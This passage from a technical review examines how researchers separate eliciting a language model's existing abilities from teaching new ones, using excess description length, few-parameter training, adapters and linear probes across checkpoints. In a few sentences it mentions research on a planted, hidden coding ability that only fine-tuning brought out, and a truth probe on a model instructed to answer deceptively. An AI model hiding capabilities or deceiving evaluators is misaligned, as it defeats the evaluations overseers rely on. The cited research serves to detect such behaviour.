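Donoway and colleagues use several simplified cases to explain how EDL behaves. In the simplest, every answer is one of four letters chosen at random. Each answer takes 2 bits to encode however long the model trains, and so does each new answer, so EDL is zero. Repeated training on the same data may let the model memorise the training answers, but this does not help it predict new ones. If memorising makes the model overconfident on new questions, its test loss rises above 2 bits and EDL becomes negative, a sign that training continued for too long.

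Training is closest to elicitation when a model already has several rules and needs to learn which one to use. Suppose it gives equal weight to eight rules, each of which produces a different answer to the first question. The correct answer provides 3 bits of information and eliminates seven of the rules. If the remaining rule is always right, later answers add no information, so the model has learned 3 bits in total and uses them on every question. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable replies. One example can show which kind of reply the task calls for.

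Their explanation overstates how much a short answer can convey. They argue that the mutual information between an answer and the correct rule, meaning how much the answer reveals about the rule on average, can be much larger than the entropy of the answer, which is mathematically impossible. If only one of the eight rules predicts "yes", then a "yes" takes 3 bits to encode and identifies the rule, but it comes up only one time in eight, and the average over both answers is 0.54 bits. Picking one of eight equally likely rules takes at least three yes-or-no answers on average. The argument about elicitation doesn't need the stronger claim, because three bits is still very little.

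Teaching is more like collecting a full set of coupons. Suppose a task has *K* separate components, the model learns each one from a single example, and learning it reduces the loss on questions about it by Δ bits. Examples arrive at random, so repeats become more common as the set fills up. After *n* examples, the expected EDL is approximately

*K*Δ × [1 − (1 + *u*)e^(−*u*)], with *u* = *n*/*K*.

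With 1,000 components and Δ = 3 bits, this gives the following figures.

| Examples | Components seen | EDL, in bits | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 14 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 793 | 0.79 |
| 1,800 | 835 | 1,611 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 | 993 | 2,879 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,999 | 0.30 |

At first the model learns something from almost every example, but each component helps with only a thousandth of the test, so most of what it learns doesn't improve the test loss. EDL per example peaks when the model has seen about five-sixths of the components, then falls because new examples mostly repeat old ones. By contrast, a model that only needs to choose one of eight rules absorbs 3 bits from the first example and nothing afterwards, so its EDL per example falls from the start.

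Answer formats can blur this contrast. If every answer begins with "The answer is", a model learns the phrase quickly and its loss drops before it gets better at the task. EDL per example may then fall at first, as in elicitation, and rise only when the model starts to learn the task. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

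EDL can also understate the importance of a rare skill because it averages over the whole test. A rule that saves 3 bits on 1% of the questions lowers the average loss by only 0.03 bits. An evaluator testing for a dangerous skill that few questions require would have to measure EDL on those questions alone.

### What the experiments found

From these cases, Donoway and colleagues derive three differences between bringing out an ability a model already has and teaching it a new one. The third concerns adapters, which are small sets of added weights that developers can train instead of the whole model. The most common kind, LoRA, freezes a weight matrix and adds to it the product of two much thinner matrices. At rank 1, the smallest setting, these are a single column and a single row, so changing a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix takes 10,000 trainable numbers instead of 25 million. If a task requires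 more information than the adapter can absorb, training the adapter should work less well than full fine-tuning.

| Measure | Existing ability | New ability |
|---|---|---|
| EDL per example as the data set grows | Falls throughout | May rise before it falls |
| Total EDL | Small for the improvement | Large for the improvement |
| EDL per trainable parameter at which adapters fall behind | About 0.01 to 0.1 bits | More than 1 bit |

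*Bits That Count*, a companion paper presented at ICML 2026, tests these predictions on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits from a single example can often bring it to a large fraction of its best performance. Teaching a new ability to a similar level takes orders of magnitude more information.

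Donoway and colleagues preview results from Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. The last appears to be named after a collection of simple children's stories, so its pretraining data presumably contained very little arithmetic. EDL per token fell steadily as the data set grew in the cases they classed as elicitation, but rose at first in those they classed as teaching. They report the same patterns across the models and across arithmetic and reasoning tasks.

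These patterns alone would be weak evidence, because researchers need some basis other than the curves for sorting natural tasks into "elicited" and "taught". The most valuable experiment therefore deliberately gave a model the prior knowledge. The researchers first taught it a skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, and then measured EDL on a task that required that skill. This earlier training changed the teaching pattern into the elicitation pattern and reduced the information needed by a factor of about 10 to 100.

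This is good evidence that prior knowledge lowers EDL. It doesn't show that a low EDL implies prior knowledge, which is what an evaluator with an unfamiliar model wants to infer. A direct test would train models on a range of skills they certainly lack, including very simple ones, and check how often the curve looked like one from elicitation.

Another control shuffled the answers among the questions, and EDL fell almost to zero. Shuffling doesn't change the format of the answers or how often each one appears, so if learning the format had contributed much to EDL in these experiments, some EDL should have remained. The control is therefore also some evidence that the measured bits concern the content of the tasks.

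The adapter results are harder to explain. Adapters fell behind full fine-tuning at far fewer bits per trainable parameter in elicitation than in teaching, even though the model has more to learn in teaching. Measured in total bits, they may still fall behind sooner in teaching. In a later paper in their series, Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The teaching threshold is close to this, so adapters may fall behind there because they run out of room. Lack of room is unlikely to explain the elicitation threshold, which is only 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter. The number or position of the trainable weights may matter more, or the optimiser may not use them well. Donoway and colleagues leave the theoretical basis of both thresholds open.

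### Training only a handful of weights

Researchers can also directly limit how much information fine-tuning can add to a model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, trains a small number of randomly chosen parameters and freezes the rest. It then measures how much of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one this closes. Training between 10 and 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, while recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. Recovery followed an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained parameters increased, across several model families and sizes, kinds of task and answer formats. The pattern also held for reasoning models and when models used more computation to answer.

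This design is useful because it caps the information in the change, however many training examples the researchers used to find it. If a parameter has 32 bits, 100 parameters hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes. The choice of which parameters to train is random, so it adds almost nothing about the task. It is hard to believe that 400 bytes could hold the knowledge of language, facts and methods that a typical benchmark requires, so the pretrained model must have supplied most of it. The argument is weaker for the rest of the gap, because ten thousand parameters hold up to 40,000 bytes. That is as much as several thousand words of plain text, enough to describe a new method in some detail.

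When a model starts near zero, as Wang and Heckel's Llama base model did, it may recover half the gap by learning little more than how to write answers in the expected form. "Up to 50%" is also the best result, not the typical one. To use the number of parameters as a test for elicitation, researchers would also need to know how many it takes to teach a model a skill it lacks. *Quantifying Elicitation* therefore presents the relationship as a potential way to tell elicitation from teaching.

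*Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) offers a rough comparison of how many numbers training must adjust in pretrained networks and in networks trained from scratch. Training adjusts a short list of numbers instead of selected individual weights, and a fixed random map turns the list into changes to many weights at once. BERT-tiny, a small pretrained language model, learned to classify the sentiment of sentences with roughly 1,800 to 2,600 numbers, equal to about 0.43% to 0.62% of the number of weights they controlled (413,314). Small networks trained from scratch needed 14% to 32%. The paper cautions against reading too much into this difference, because the networks, data, frozen weights and standards of success all differed. A small image model also needed a longer list to sort pictures into 100 categories than into 10, with almost the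 same number of weights. How many numbers are needed therefore depends on the difficulty of the task as well as on earlier training.

Training very few parameters may also fail because the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is too low. In *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024), models with up to 13 billion parameters needed a higher learning rate when researchers trained a smaller share of the weights, chosen at random. A researcher who kept the usual rate could wrongly conclude that 100 parameters were too few. *Quantifying Elicitation* is right to treat its counts as upper bounds on the number required.

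Ward, Riechers and Shai trained a rank-1 adapter on Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct and recovered 73% to 90% of the reasoning-test performance achieved by training every parameter. They could also interpret many of the changes the adapter made. This suggests that much of the improvement in reasoning needs only a small change to the weights, although a rank-1 adapter that covers many matrices in a model of this size can contain millions of parameters. The 73% to 90% figures are not directly comparable with the shares of the gap above.

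### When the number of bits misleads

EDL depends on the training procedure as well as the model. Suppose the researchers repeat the four-example run with a much lower learning rate. The losses in the first pass are now 3.0, 2.9, 2.8 and 2.7, and many further passes over the same examples bring the test loss down to 0.2. The message takes 11.4 bits instead of 4.0, and EDL rises from 3.2 to 10.6. The starting model, data and final test loss are unchanged, so the extra bits reflect only the slower start. Donoway and colleagues accept this dependence and recommend holding the procedure fixed in comparisons. Even then, the chosen learning rate may suit one model better than another.

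Slow learning can also produce the rise in EDL per example that should indicate teaching. If the thousand-example run is stopped after 250 examples and the loss at that point is used as the test loss, the loss has fallen by 0.7 bits and EDL per example is 0.35 bits. Stopping after 500 examples gives 0.7 bits per example, and stopping after 1,000 gives 1.4. The curve rises even though there are no separate components to collect. A model that had the ability from the start but adjusted to the task in small, even steps would produce the same curve. Researchers could check for this by repeating the measurement with several learning rates.

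A low EDL is evidence of elicitation only when performance has also improved a great deal, because otherwise it may mean that training failed. If the test loss never improves, the message is no longer than it would be for new answers, and EDL is zero, just as it is for random labels. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication* describes models with 2 to 12 layers that stayed below 1% accuracy at multiplying two four-digit numbers after standard fine-tuning. A low EDL in such a case would be a sign of failed training.

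A model can improve a lot from only a few bits even if it didn't already have the ability. For example, a new operation might add two numbers and then add 7. If a model can add and assigns equal probability to a thousand simple variations on addition, identifying this one takes about 10 bits. The model had never used the rule, but it could already do both additions. EDL in effect measures how far a task is from what the model would readily try, and a new combination of familiar concepts can be very close. Counting bits doesn't settle whether such a combination is a new capability, a question that also arose with composing skills in reinforcement learning.

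The opposite error is also possible, because some stored knowledge is hard to reach, as it was in the models trained on one biography per person. If the test asked about people covered in the fine-tuning, EDL would grow with each person, as it does when a model collects components. If the test asked about other people, both EDL and the improvement would stay low. Neither result would look like elicitation, although the facts were already in the weights. *The Elicitation Game* likewise found that only fine-tuning could bring out a coding ability that researchers had planted and hidden.

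A few bits can also improve an answer substantially when a more capable model chooses them. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a small model improves its answer by asking a more capable one yes-or-no questions. Up to ten replies closed 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests in science, mathematics and programming, and 7% to 38% on harder ones. The small model receives these bits while it is answering, so they are not part of any EDL. But ten replies can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, and the stronger model could see the problem when it judged each question. The small model may therefore have been able to write a good solution but not to recognise it, with the replies supplying that judgement. When a short message is enough, the receiver must already have most of what the message relies on, but the part it lacked may still be essential to the task.

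EDL currently applies only to training on labelled examples, so it cannot yet settle the dispute over reinforcement learning and pass@k. A reward that marks an attempt right or wrong carries at most one bit, and on a problem the model solves 1% of the time, it carries 0.08 bits on average. Someone would have to work out how much of the information from many thousands of attempts improves performance on new problems.

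Researchers calculate EDL entirely from a model's predictions, so Donoway and colleagues describe it as a measure of predictive compression, not of what the model represents. They note that models with similar EDL may differ greatly internally. A training run that absorbs only a few bits may have made an existing representation of the task easier to access without changing it, or it may have made a small change to the representation that helps with every question.

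## Probes on hidden states at successive checkpoints

To find out what changed inside a model, researchers can train a linear probe on the hidden states of each checkpoint and plot the probe's accuracy alongside the model's own score. *Probing Across Time* (2021), an early study of this kind, used RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, to examine when in pretraining the model acquired different kinds of knowledge.

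### Running the same probe on every checkpoint

The researchers freeze a checkpoint's weights, run labelled examples through it, and record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token position. They train a probe on most of these states and test it on the rest. They repeat this at each checkpoint with the same examples and settings. They also prompt each checkpoint with the same questions, then compare how probe accuracy and answer accuracy change across checkpoints.

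| Probe accuracy | Model's own accuracy | Simplest explanation | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The representation improved and the model uses it | Access improved as well, or the model uses something else |
| Rises | Flat | A representation formed that ordinary questions don't reach | The probe learned the task, or found information the model never uses |
| Flat | Rises | Access improved | The probe was already near its maximum, or the model works out the answer as it writes |
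| Flat | Flat | Neither changed | The representation changed in a way that neither test detects |

Researchers usually train a new probe at each checkpoint, so they can find the information even if its direction in the hidden state has changed. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) instead fits probes for true and false statements once, on the original model, and applies them to fine-tuned versions. If a fixed probe's accuracy falls, the information may still be present in a different direction.

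The other choice is which layer to probe. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) probed a six-layer model for the current subgoal of an agent in a simple grid world. Probe accuracy jumped from 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network, but near the output layer it got worse after 100,000 training steps. A study that probed only the last layer could have concluded that the model was losing the concept.

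Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, reports many cases where the probe succeeds before the model does. Small transformers learned eight tasks at once, including reversing a list of digits and adding numbers. At each checkpoint, Billa trained probes to predict the correct output token. At the last checkpoint before the 85-million-parameter model reached a sustained 50% accuracy on reversing five digits, the model got none of the answers right, while the probe got 77% of the tokens right. At the equivalent checkpoint for adding two-digit numbers, the model got 48% of the answers right and the probe got 84% of the tokens right.

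These figures exaggerate the gap because the model is scored on whole answers and the probe on single tokens. If errors were independent, 77% accuracy per token would give 27% of five-digit reversals fully right, which still leaves a clear gap. For addition, 84% would give 59% of three-digit sums and 71% of two-digit ones. The parity results are even weaker. The model spells out "ODD" or "EVEN" one letter at a time, and the first letter determines the rest. If the probe's score covers every letter, a probe that guessed the first at random and completed the word correctly would score about 86%, and Billa's probes scored 87% to 94%. Comparing the probe with the model's own accuracy per token would remove this problem.

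### When the probe learns the task itself

Billa also found that probes sometimes did well on networks with random weights, and attributes this to the probe's own capacity to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure that capacity. They probed ELMo, a language model from before BERT, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They then built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is

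selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the large one can memorise nearly anything about individual words, so its accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo encodes grammar.

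Selectivity and accuracy can also rank representations differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise. Similarly, if training between two checkpoints made individual words easier to identify, a grammar probe could improve even though the model represented grammar no better.

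*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a weakness in this control. The hidden states encode which word is present, so they may contain the information needed to predict the random tags. The paper's prompt-based probe scored 74% on those tags and so appeared unselective, although other tests indicated the opposite. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show whether the model encodes the property.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. Alice again sends labels to Bob, as in the calculation of excess description length, but here both have the hidden states and only the probe learns. She sends the labels in blocks, the first without any model. The message has length

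*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(block *i* + 1 | hidden states),

where *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first block, *K* is the number of possible labels, and *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. If the states encode the property clearly, the probe learns it from few examples and the later blocks are cheap. Voita and Titov also tried a second code,

*L* = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ *p*(label | hidden state)],

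in which the first term is the cost of describing the probe's weights, given their distributions before training (α) and after it (β). The second is the average cost of the labels under the trained probe. The two codes gave similar results. The figures below are for the first code.

| Source of the vectors | Labels | Accuracy | Message, in thousands of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | Parts of speech | 93.7 | 173 |
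| Word embeddings | Random tags | 96.3 | 302 |
| First layer | Parts of speech | 97.5 | 96 |
| First layer | Random tags | 91.9 | 515 |

On the word embeddings, which don't depend on context, the probe predicts random tags more accurately than real ones. But the message for the random tags is much longer, because the probe has to memorise them one word at a time.

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy whose layers above the embeddings had random weights. A probe on the random copy's first layer still identified parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy, against 97.8% for the trained model, though the message was 53% longer than for the trained model. An untrained network mixes information from neighbouring words, and a probe can exploit that mixture. A checkpoint study therefore needs to measure how far accuracy exceeds this baseline. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*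 (2026) similarly treats information that a probe can decode as having emerged in pretraining only if the probe does better on the trained model than on a random network of the same design.

### Surface cues

A probe can score higher on a trained network than on an untrained one and still rely on something simpler than the concept it is supposed to detect. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) trained probes on 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, one for every 1,000 steps. Probes for moral content reached about 97% accuracy when a single morally loaded word determined the label, but levelled off near 77% when the label depended on how several words combined.

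To check that the second kind of probe was not just reacting to particular words, the researchers tested it on sentence constructions absent from its training data. They compared it with a classifier that was given the words in each sentence but not their order. That classifier scored about 60% on the new constructions. The probe passed that score by step 2,000 and levelled off near 82%, so the hidden states had come to encode something about how the words combine.

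*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a worked solution will lead the model to the right answer. States from early in a solution succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers also trained probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, so position alone does not explain their performance.

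### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

Information in a hidden state may have no effect on the output. To test for an effect, researchers change the hidden state along the probe's direction *w* and let the model continue. For example, they can remove that direction from the state *h* by computing

*h*′ = *h* − ((*w*·*h*)/(*w*·*w*)) *w*.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe to predict a property from BERT's hidden states, removed the directions the probe used, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words. Because any removal does some damage, they compared the result with the effect of removing an equal number of random directions.

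| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 kinds) | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

When BERT's input included the word it had to predict, removing part-of-speech information hurt its predictions, but removing phrase boundaries slightly improved them, even though a probe could decode the boundaries well. When the word was hidden, as in most of BERT's training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. The boundaries therefore seem to matter a little when BERT has to predict a word from its context.

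Even when a probe's direction affects the output, it may do so through only part of what the probe reads. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B and broke its direction down into features, which are learned directions discussed in a later section. They told the model to answer factual questions deceptively and removed small groups of features. On statements they had not used to choose the features, removing those that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer changed 12.2% of answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 8.5%, and removing random features changed 1.0%. The first two results differ as expected, but only modestly, and they come from one model and one task.

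An intervention may also fail because of how the probe was fitted. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that probes fitted by ordinary least squares could decode a variable from a small transformer, but intervening on the probes' directions had the wrong effect. Ridge regression, which penalises large probe weights, gave directions close to those the researchers found by optimising the intervention's effect directly. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer hidden states that changed the model's answer when swapped, although probes could recover little about the count from them. Low probe accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the information. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) adds that a linear probe can fail even on a linear representation if many concepts share the same dimensions.

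Repeating the intervention at each checkpoint would make the curves easier to interpret. Suppose a probe becomes accurate at step 5,000, but changing the hidden state along the probe's direction affects the model's answers only from step 20,000. The information was present for 15,000 steps before the model used it, so the later gain may well come from easier access.

### Seven versions of one model

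*Reasoning as State Transition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the most extensive use of probes to study what post-training changes. It compares two pretrained, two instruction-tuned and three reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-7B. One of the pretrained models is general, and the other had further pretraining on mathematics. Two of the reasoning models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and the third with reinforcement learning. The seven models are branches of a family rather than successive checkpoints of one run. Five of the six models derived from the general base model include the extra mathematics pretraining.

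The models worked on four kinds of problem. In Zebra puzzles, they had to work out who lives in which house from a list of clues. In MuseD, they had to work out what follows from a chain of statements such as "All S are Q". MATH consists of competition problems, and HaluEval tests knowledge of facts and requires little reasoning. Zebra puzzles and MuseD had three levels of difficulty each, and every kind of problem had true-or-false and multiple-choice versions, which made 16 tasks in total.

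The probe predicts the answer from the last layer's hidden state at the last token of the problem, before the model has written anything. Zhang and colleagues add special tokens that mark what the question is about. They train the embeddings of these tokens, a small adapter on the embedding layer and a linear classifier together, and freeze all other weights. The probe is therefore not purely linear. The trained embeddings change what the network computes, so the probe measures what the model can work out in a single pass from a tuned input, which may be more than it works out from an ordinary prompt.

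The probe was more accurate than the model's written answers on 10 of the 16 tasks. Post-training improved the written answers considerably but raised the probe's accuracy by less than 5 points at nearly every stage. The last two columns below give the largest gain over the base model by any of the six other models.

| Task | Guessing | Probe, random weights | Probe, base model | Gain in probe accuracy | Gain in written answers |
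|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, hard, true or false | 50.0 | 52.2 | 60.3 | 2.1 | 30.1 |
| Zebra, easy, multiple choice | 40.0 | 43.3 | 78.9 | 2.9 | 31.4 |
| MuseD, hard, multiple choice | 25.0 | 35.3 | 89.1 | 3.4 | 15.9 |
| MuseD, easy, multiple choice | 25.0 | 57.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 14.2 |
| MATH, true or false | 50.0 | 53.7 | 64.9 | 10.8 | 49.1 |
| MATH, two options | 50.0 | 51.5 | 61.0 | 12.1 | 54.3 |
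| HaluEval, true or false | 50.0 | 52.3 | 60.0 | 2.4 | 10.8 |

The same contrast appeared in versions of Llama 3.1 8B and, less consistently, in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The probe's accuracy stays nearly flat while the output improves, which is the third of the four patterns in the table. At least some of the gain comes from easier access. On the two-option version of MATH, the accuracy of written answers rose by more than 54 points, so the base model must have scored below 46%, worse than guessing. It must often have failed to give a valid answer, and a model can learn to give one without understanding mathematics any better.

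The probe beat the model's written answers on 10 tasks, but this is weaker evidence of hidden reasoning because the probe learned from 20,000 labelled examples on the Zebra and MuseD tasks, while the model answered without that training. MuseD also appears to have a surface cue. Under the rules of the syllogism, a conclusion contains "not" if one of the premises does, and it concerns "one" instead of "all" if one of the premises does. Every premise is necessary at the easy and medium levels, so these words nearly determine the answer. The probe scored 100% on all four of those tasks, and its accuracy fell to about 90% at the hard level, where irrelevant premises make the cue less reliable. Even when the model had random weights, the probe scored 55% and 57% on the medium and easy multiple-choice versions. Zhang and colleagues state that a randomly initialised model does no better than guessing,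 which is roughly true for the other tasks but not for these.

They also give a mathematical argument that the probe could not have learned the tasks by itself. If its trained parts can hold *P* bits and there are *N* examples with random true-or-false labels, its expected accuracy on those examples is at most

1/2 + √((ln 2/2) × *P*/*N*).

With 20,000 examples, this limit is below 100% only if *P* is less than about 14,400 bits. The linear classifier alone has about 7,000 weights of 16 bits each, so the formula rules out very little unless the effective capacity is far smaller. Random labels also contain no cues for a classifier to find. The untrained baseline is the better argument, and it supports the claim for Zebra puzzles and MATH.

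The probe's accuracy also improved less uniformly than the summary suggests. On the true-or-false version of MATH, it rose from 64.9% to about 75.7%, or from 30% to 51% of the problems after correcting for guessing. Some of this gain may come from the extra pretraining on mathematics, but a better representation explains part of it on this task.

### How the hidden states change as the model writes

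On Zebra puzzles and MATH, the best reasoning models' written answers were more accurate than the probe's predictions from the hidden state before writing began. Easier access to an answer already in that state cannot explain the difference unless the probe missed much of what the state contained. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave each model increasingly long portions of its own written reasoning, up to 5,120 tokens, and trained probes on the hidden states after each portion.

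Probe accuracy stayed about the same throughout on the factual questions. It rose as the reasoning went on for Zebra puzzles and MATH, most in the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It fell on MuseD, where it had started close to perfect.

The probe's initial confidence in the correct answer was also a poor predictor of whether the model would answer correctly. Zhang and colleagues measured this with a score that is 0.5 if the two are unrelated and 1 if the probe separates right from wrong answers perfectly. For the instruction-tuned model on hard true-or-false Zebra puzzles, the score was 0.55 before the reasoning and 0.86 after it. For one of the models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 0.57 to 0.90 on MATH. They conclude that the models construct the solution as they write instead of putting an initial judgement into words. However, the probe's initial predictions on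 these problems were often wrong, which would weaken the early correlation in any case. The later correlation is partly to be expected, because the reasoning may state the answer, and a probe can then read it from the text.

To find out what drives the change, the researchers gave the instruction-tuned model reasoning from different sources. The probe's accuracy did not improve with rows of dots of the same length, repetitions of the problem, or reasoning about an unrelated problem. In the earlier experiments on factual recall, by contrast, repeating "Let me think." many times helped Gemini 2.5 Flash. Extra computation may be enough to find a stored fact but not to work through a puzzle, though the two sets of experiments also used different models and measures.

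Reasoning from another model did change the instruction-tuned model's probe accuracy, which then followed that of the model that had written the text. The base model's hidden states also improved when it read reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. Zhang and colleagues infer that the content of the text matters far more than the differences between the models' weights. This is convincing for reading a solution but less so for writing one, because the borrowed text already contains the intermediate results and the choice of steps, as the borrowed tokens did in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. Differences in weights must also explain why one model writes better reasoning than another.

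Probe accuracy at the start of a solution could stay nearly flat across checkpoints even if the model had learned something new, because the probe was trained to predict the final answer. Post-training may instead have improved how the model represents the next step, and that representation may form only once the solution is under way. Researchers could test this by giving each checkpoint the same half-finished solution and probing for a valid next step. If the base model's hidden states encoded that step as clearly as the trained model's, and changing them along the probe's direction led the base model to write it, easier access to existing concepts would explain much more of the gain.

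## When the output layer lags behind the hidden states

A probe can find information in a hidden state that the model's answers don't show. During pretraining, this may happen because the readout starts as random numbers and has to learn where in the hidden state each kind of information lies. Until it does, the model's outputs understate what its hidden states encode, so a learning curve based on those outputs shows an ability appearing later than it did. He et al. measured this lag, mostly in Pythia models, and then trained small models to test whether the readout's learning speed affects it.

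### Splitting a change in a token's score

A token's score, or logit, is *h*·*w*, the product of the hidden state and the token's row in the readout. Multiplying out the new logit, (*h* + Δ*h*)·(*w* + Δ*w*), and subtracting the old one gives the three-part change introduced earlier,

Δℓ = Δ*h*·*w* + *h*·Δ*w* + Δ*h*·Δ*w*.

The first term is what the new state would have added with the old readout, and the second is what the new readout would have added with the old state. The third is nonzero only if both changed, and it can be negative.

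A model's choice between "are" and "is" depends only on the difference between their logits. This margin is *h*·*d*, where *h* is the hidden state and *d* is the output layer's row for "are" minus its row for "is". The model prefers "are" when the margin is positive. Suppose *h* is (1, 0) after a plural subject and (−1, 0) after a singular one, and *d* is (0, 1). Both margins are zero, so the model has no preference, although a probe that reads the first coordinate of *h* would be right every time. If training then changes *d* to (1, 0), the margins become 1 and −1, and the model gets both sentences right with the same hidden states as before.

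The states could also have turned instead, or both could have turned halfway. For the plural sentence, the formula divides the gain as follows.

| What turned | State term | Readout term | Joint term | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden state only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each by 45 degrees | 0.707 | 0.707 | −0.414 | 1 |

The outputs and learning curves are identical in all three cases. In each case, the first checkpoint already encoded number, so a probe would have found it from the start.

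### Three ways to read one hidden state

He and colleagues took the hidden state at the end of each prompt, just before the readout, and tested it in three ways. Native expression is the share of prompts on which the model's own readout gives the correct answer a higher logit than the wrong one. A readout swap recomputes this share with another checkpoint's readout, so any difference comes from the readout term. A linear probe uses a direction fitted to labelled examples instead of either readout.

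Their simplest test has 320 prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", half with plural subjects, so a model that always prefers the same verb scores 50%. Other prompts use more verbs or put a clause between subject and verb. The table gives accuracies at step 512 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps, with the native result at step 2,000 for comparison. The "best other readout" is the best readout from any other checkpoint except the last, chosen on half the prompts and scored on the rest.

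| Model and prompt | Probe | Own readout | Best other readout | Own readout, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 6.9B, "The judge by the street" | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 1B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 1B, "The judge by the street" | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| 1B, "The author that admires the senators" | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

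The probe was thus close to its ceiling while the outputs were at chance or worse. Probes on the prompt's words alone, or on random numbers, stayed near chance on the simplest test. The probe's lead was short. On the first two kinds of prompt in the larger model, native expression had already risen by step 1,000, the next released Pythia checkpoint, so nobody can tell from these checkpoints exactly how long the lead lasted. The probe had no such lead in sentences that call for "himself" or "herself", where it improved together with the outputs of the 6.9B model.

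None of the later readouts in the fourth column worked on the step-512 hidden states, although one might have if those states had needed only a better readout. Either the hidden states also had to change before the model could answer, or the later readouts are suited to the coordinates of later hidden states and can't read early ones. So the comparison between probe and output shows that the information was present and unexpressed, but not that the readout was what prevented the model from answering.

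### Wrong answers can still carry the information

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) give a further reason for caution in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. They imagine a model with two possible answers, 0 and 1. The first logit is always 0, and the second is −2 when the correct answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The model always chooses 0 because its logit is always higher, even though the second logit identifies the correct answer. The readout therefore preserves all the information about the answer, and the error occurs only when the logits are compared.

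Something similar could explain the scores of 0.50 in the table. If the margin of "are" over "is" were −3 after singular subjects and −1 after plural ones, the model would always choose "is" and score 50%, but a cutoff at −2 would sort every sentence correctly. A probe can learn that cutoff, while the model's is fixed at zero. The score of 0.22 is clearer evidence that the two logits already contained a good deal of information about the subject, because reversing each answer would make 78% of them correct. The model still couldn't use that information to answer correctly, but the cause may have been a simple preference for one verb or a reversed sign rather than a readout that missed the information altogether.

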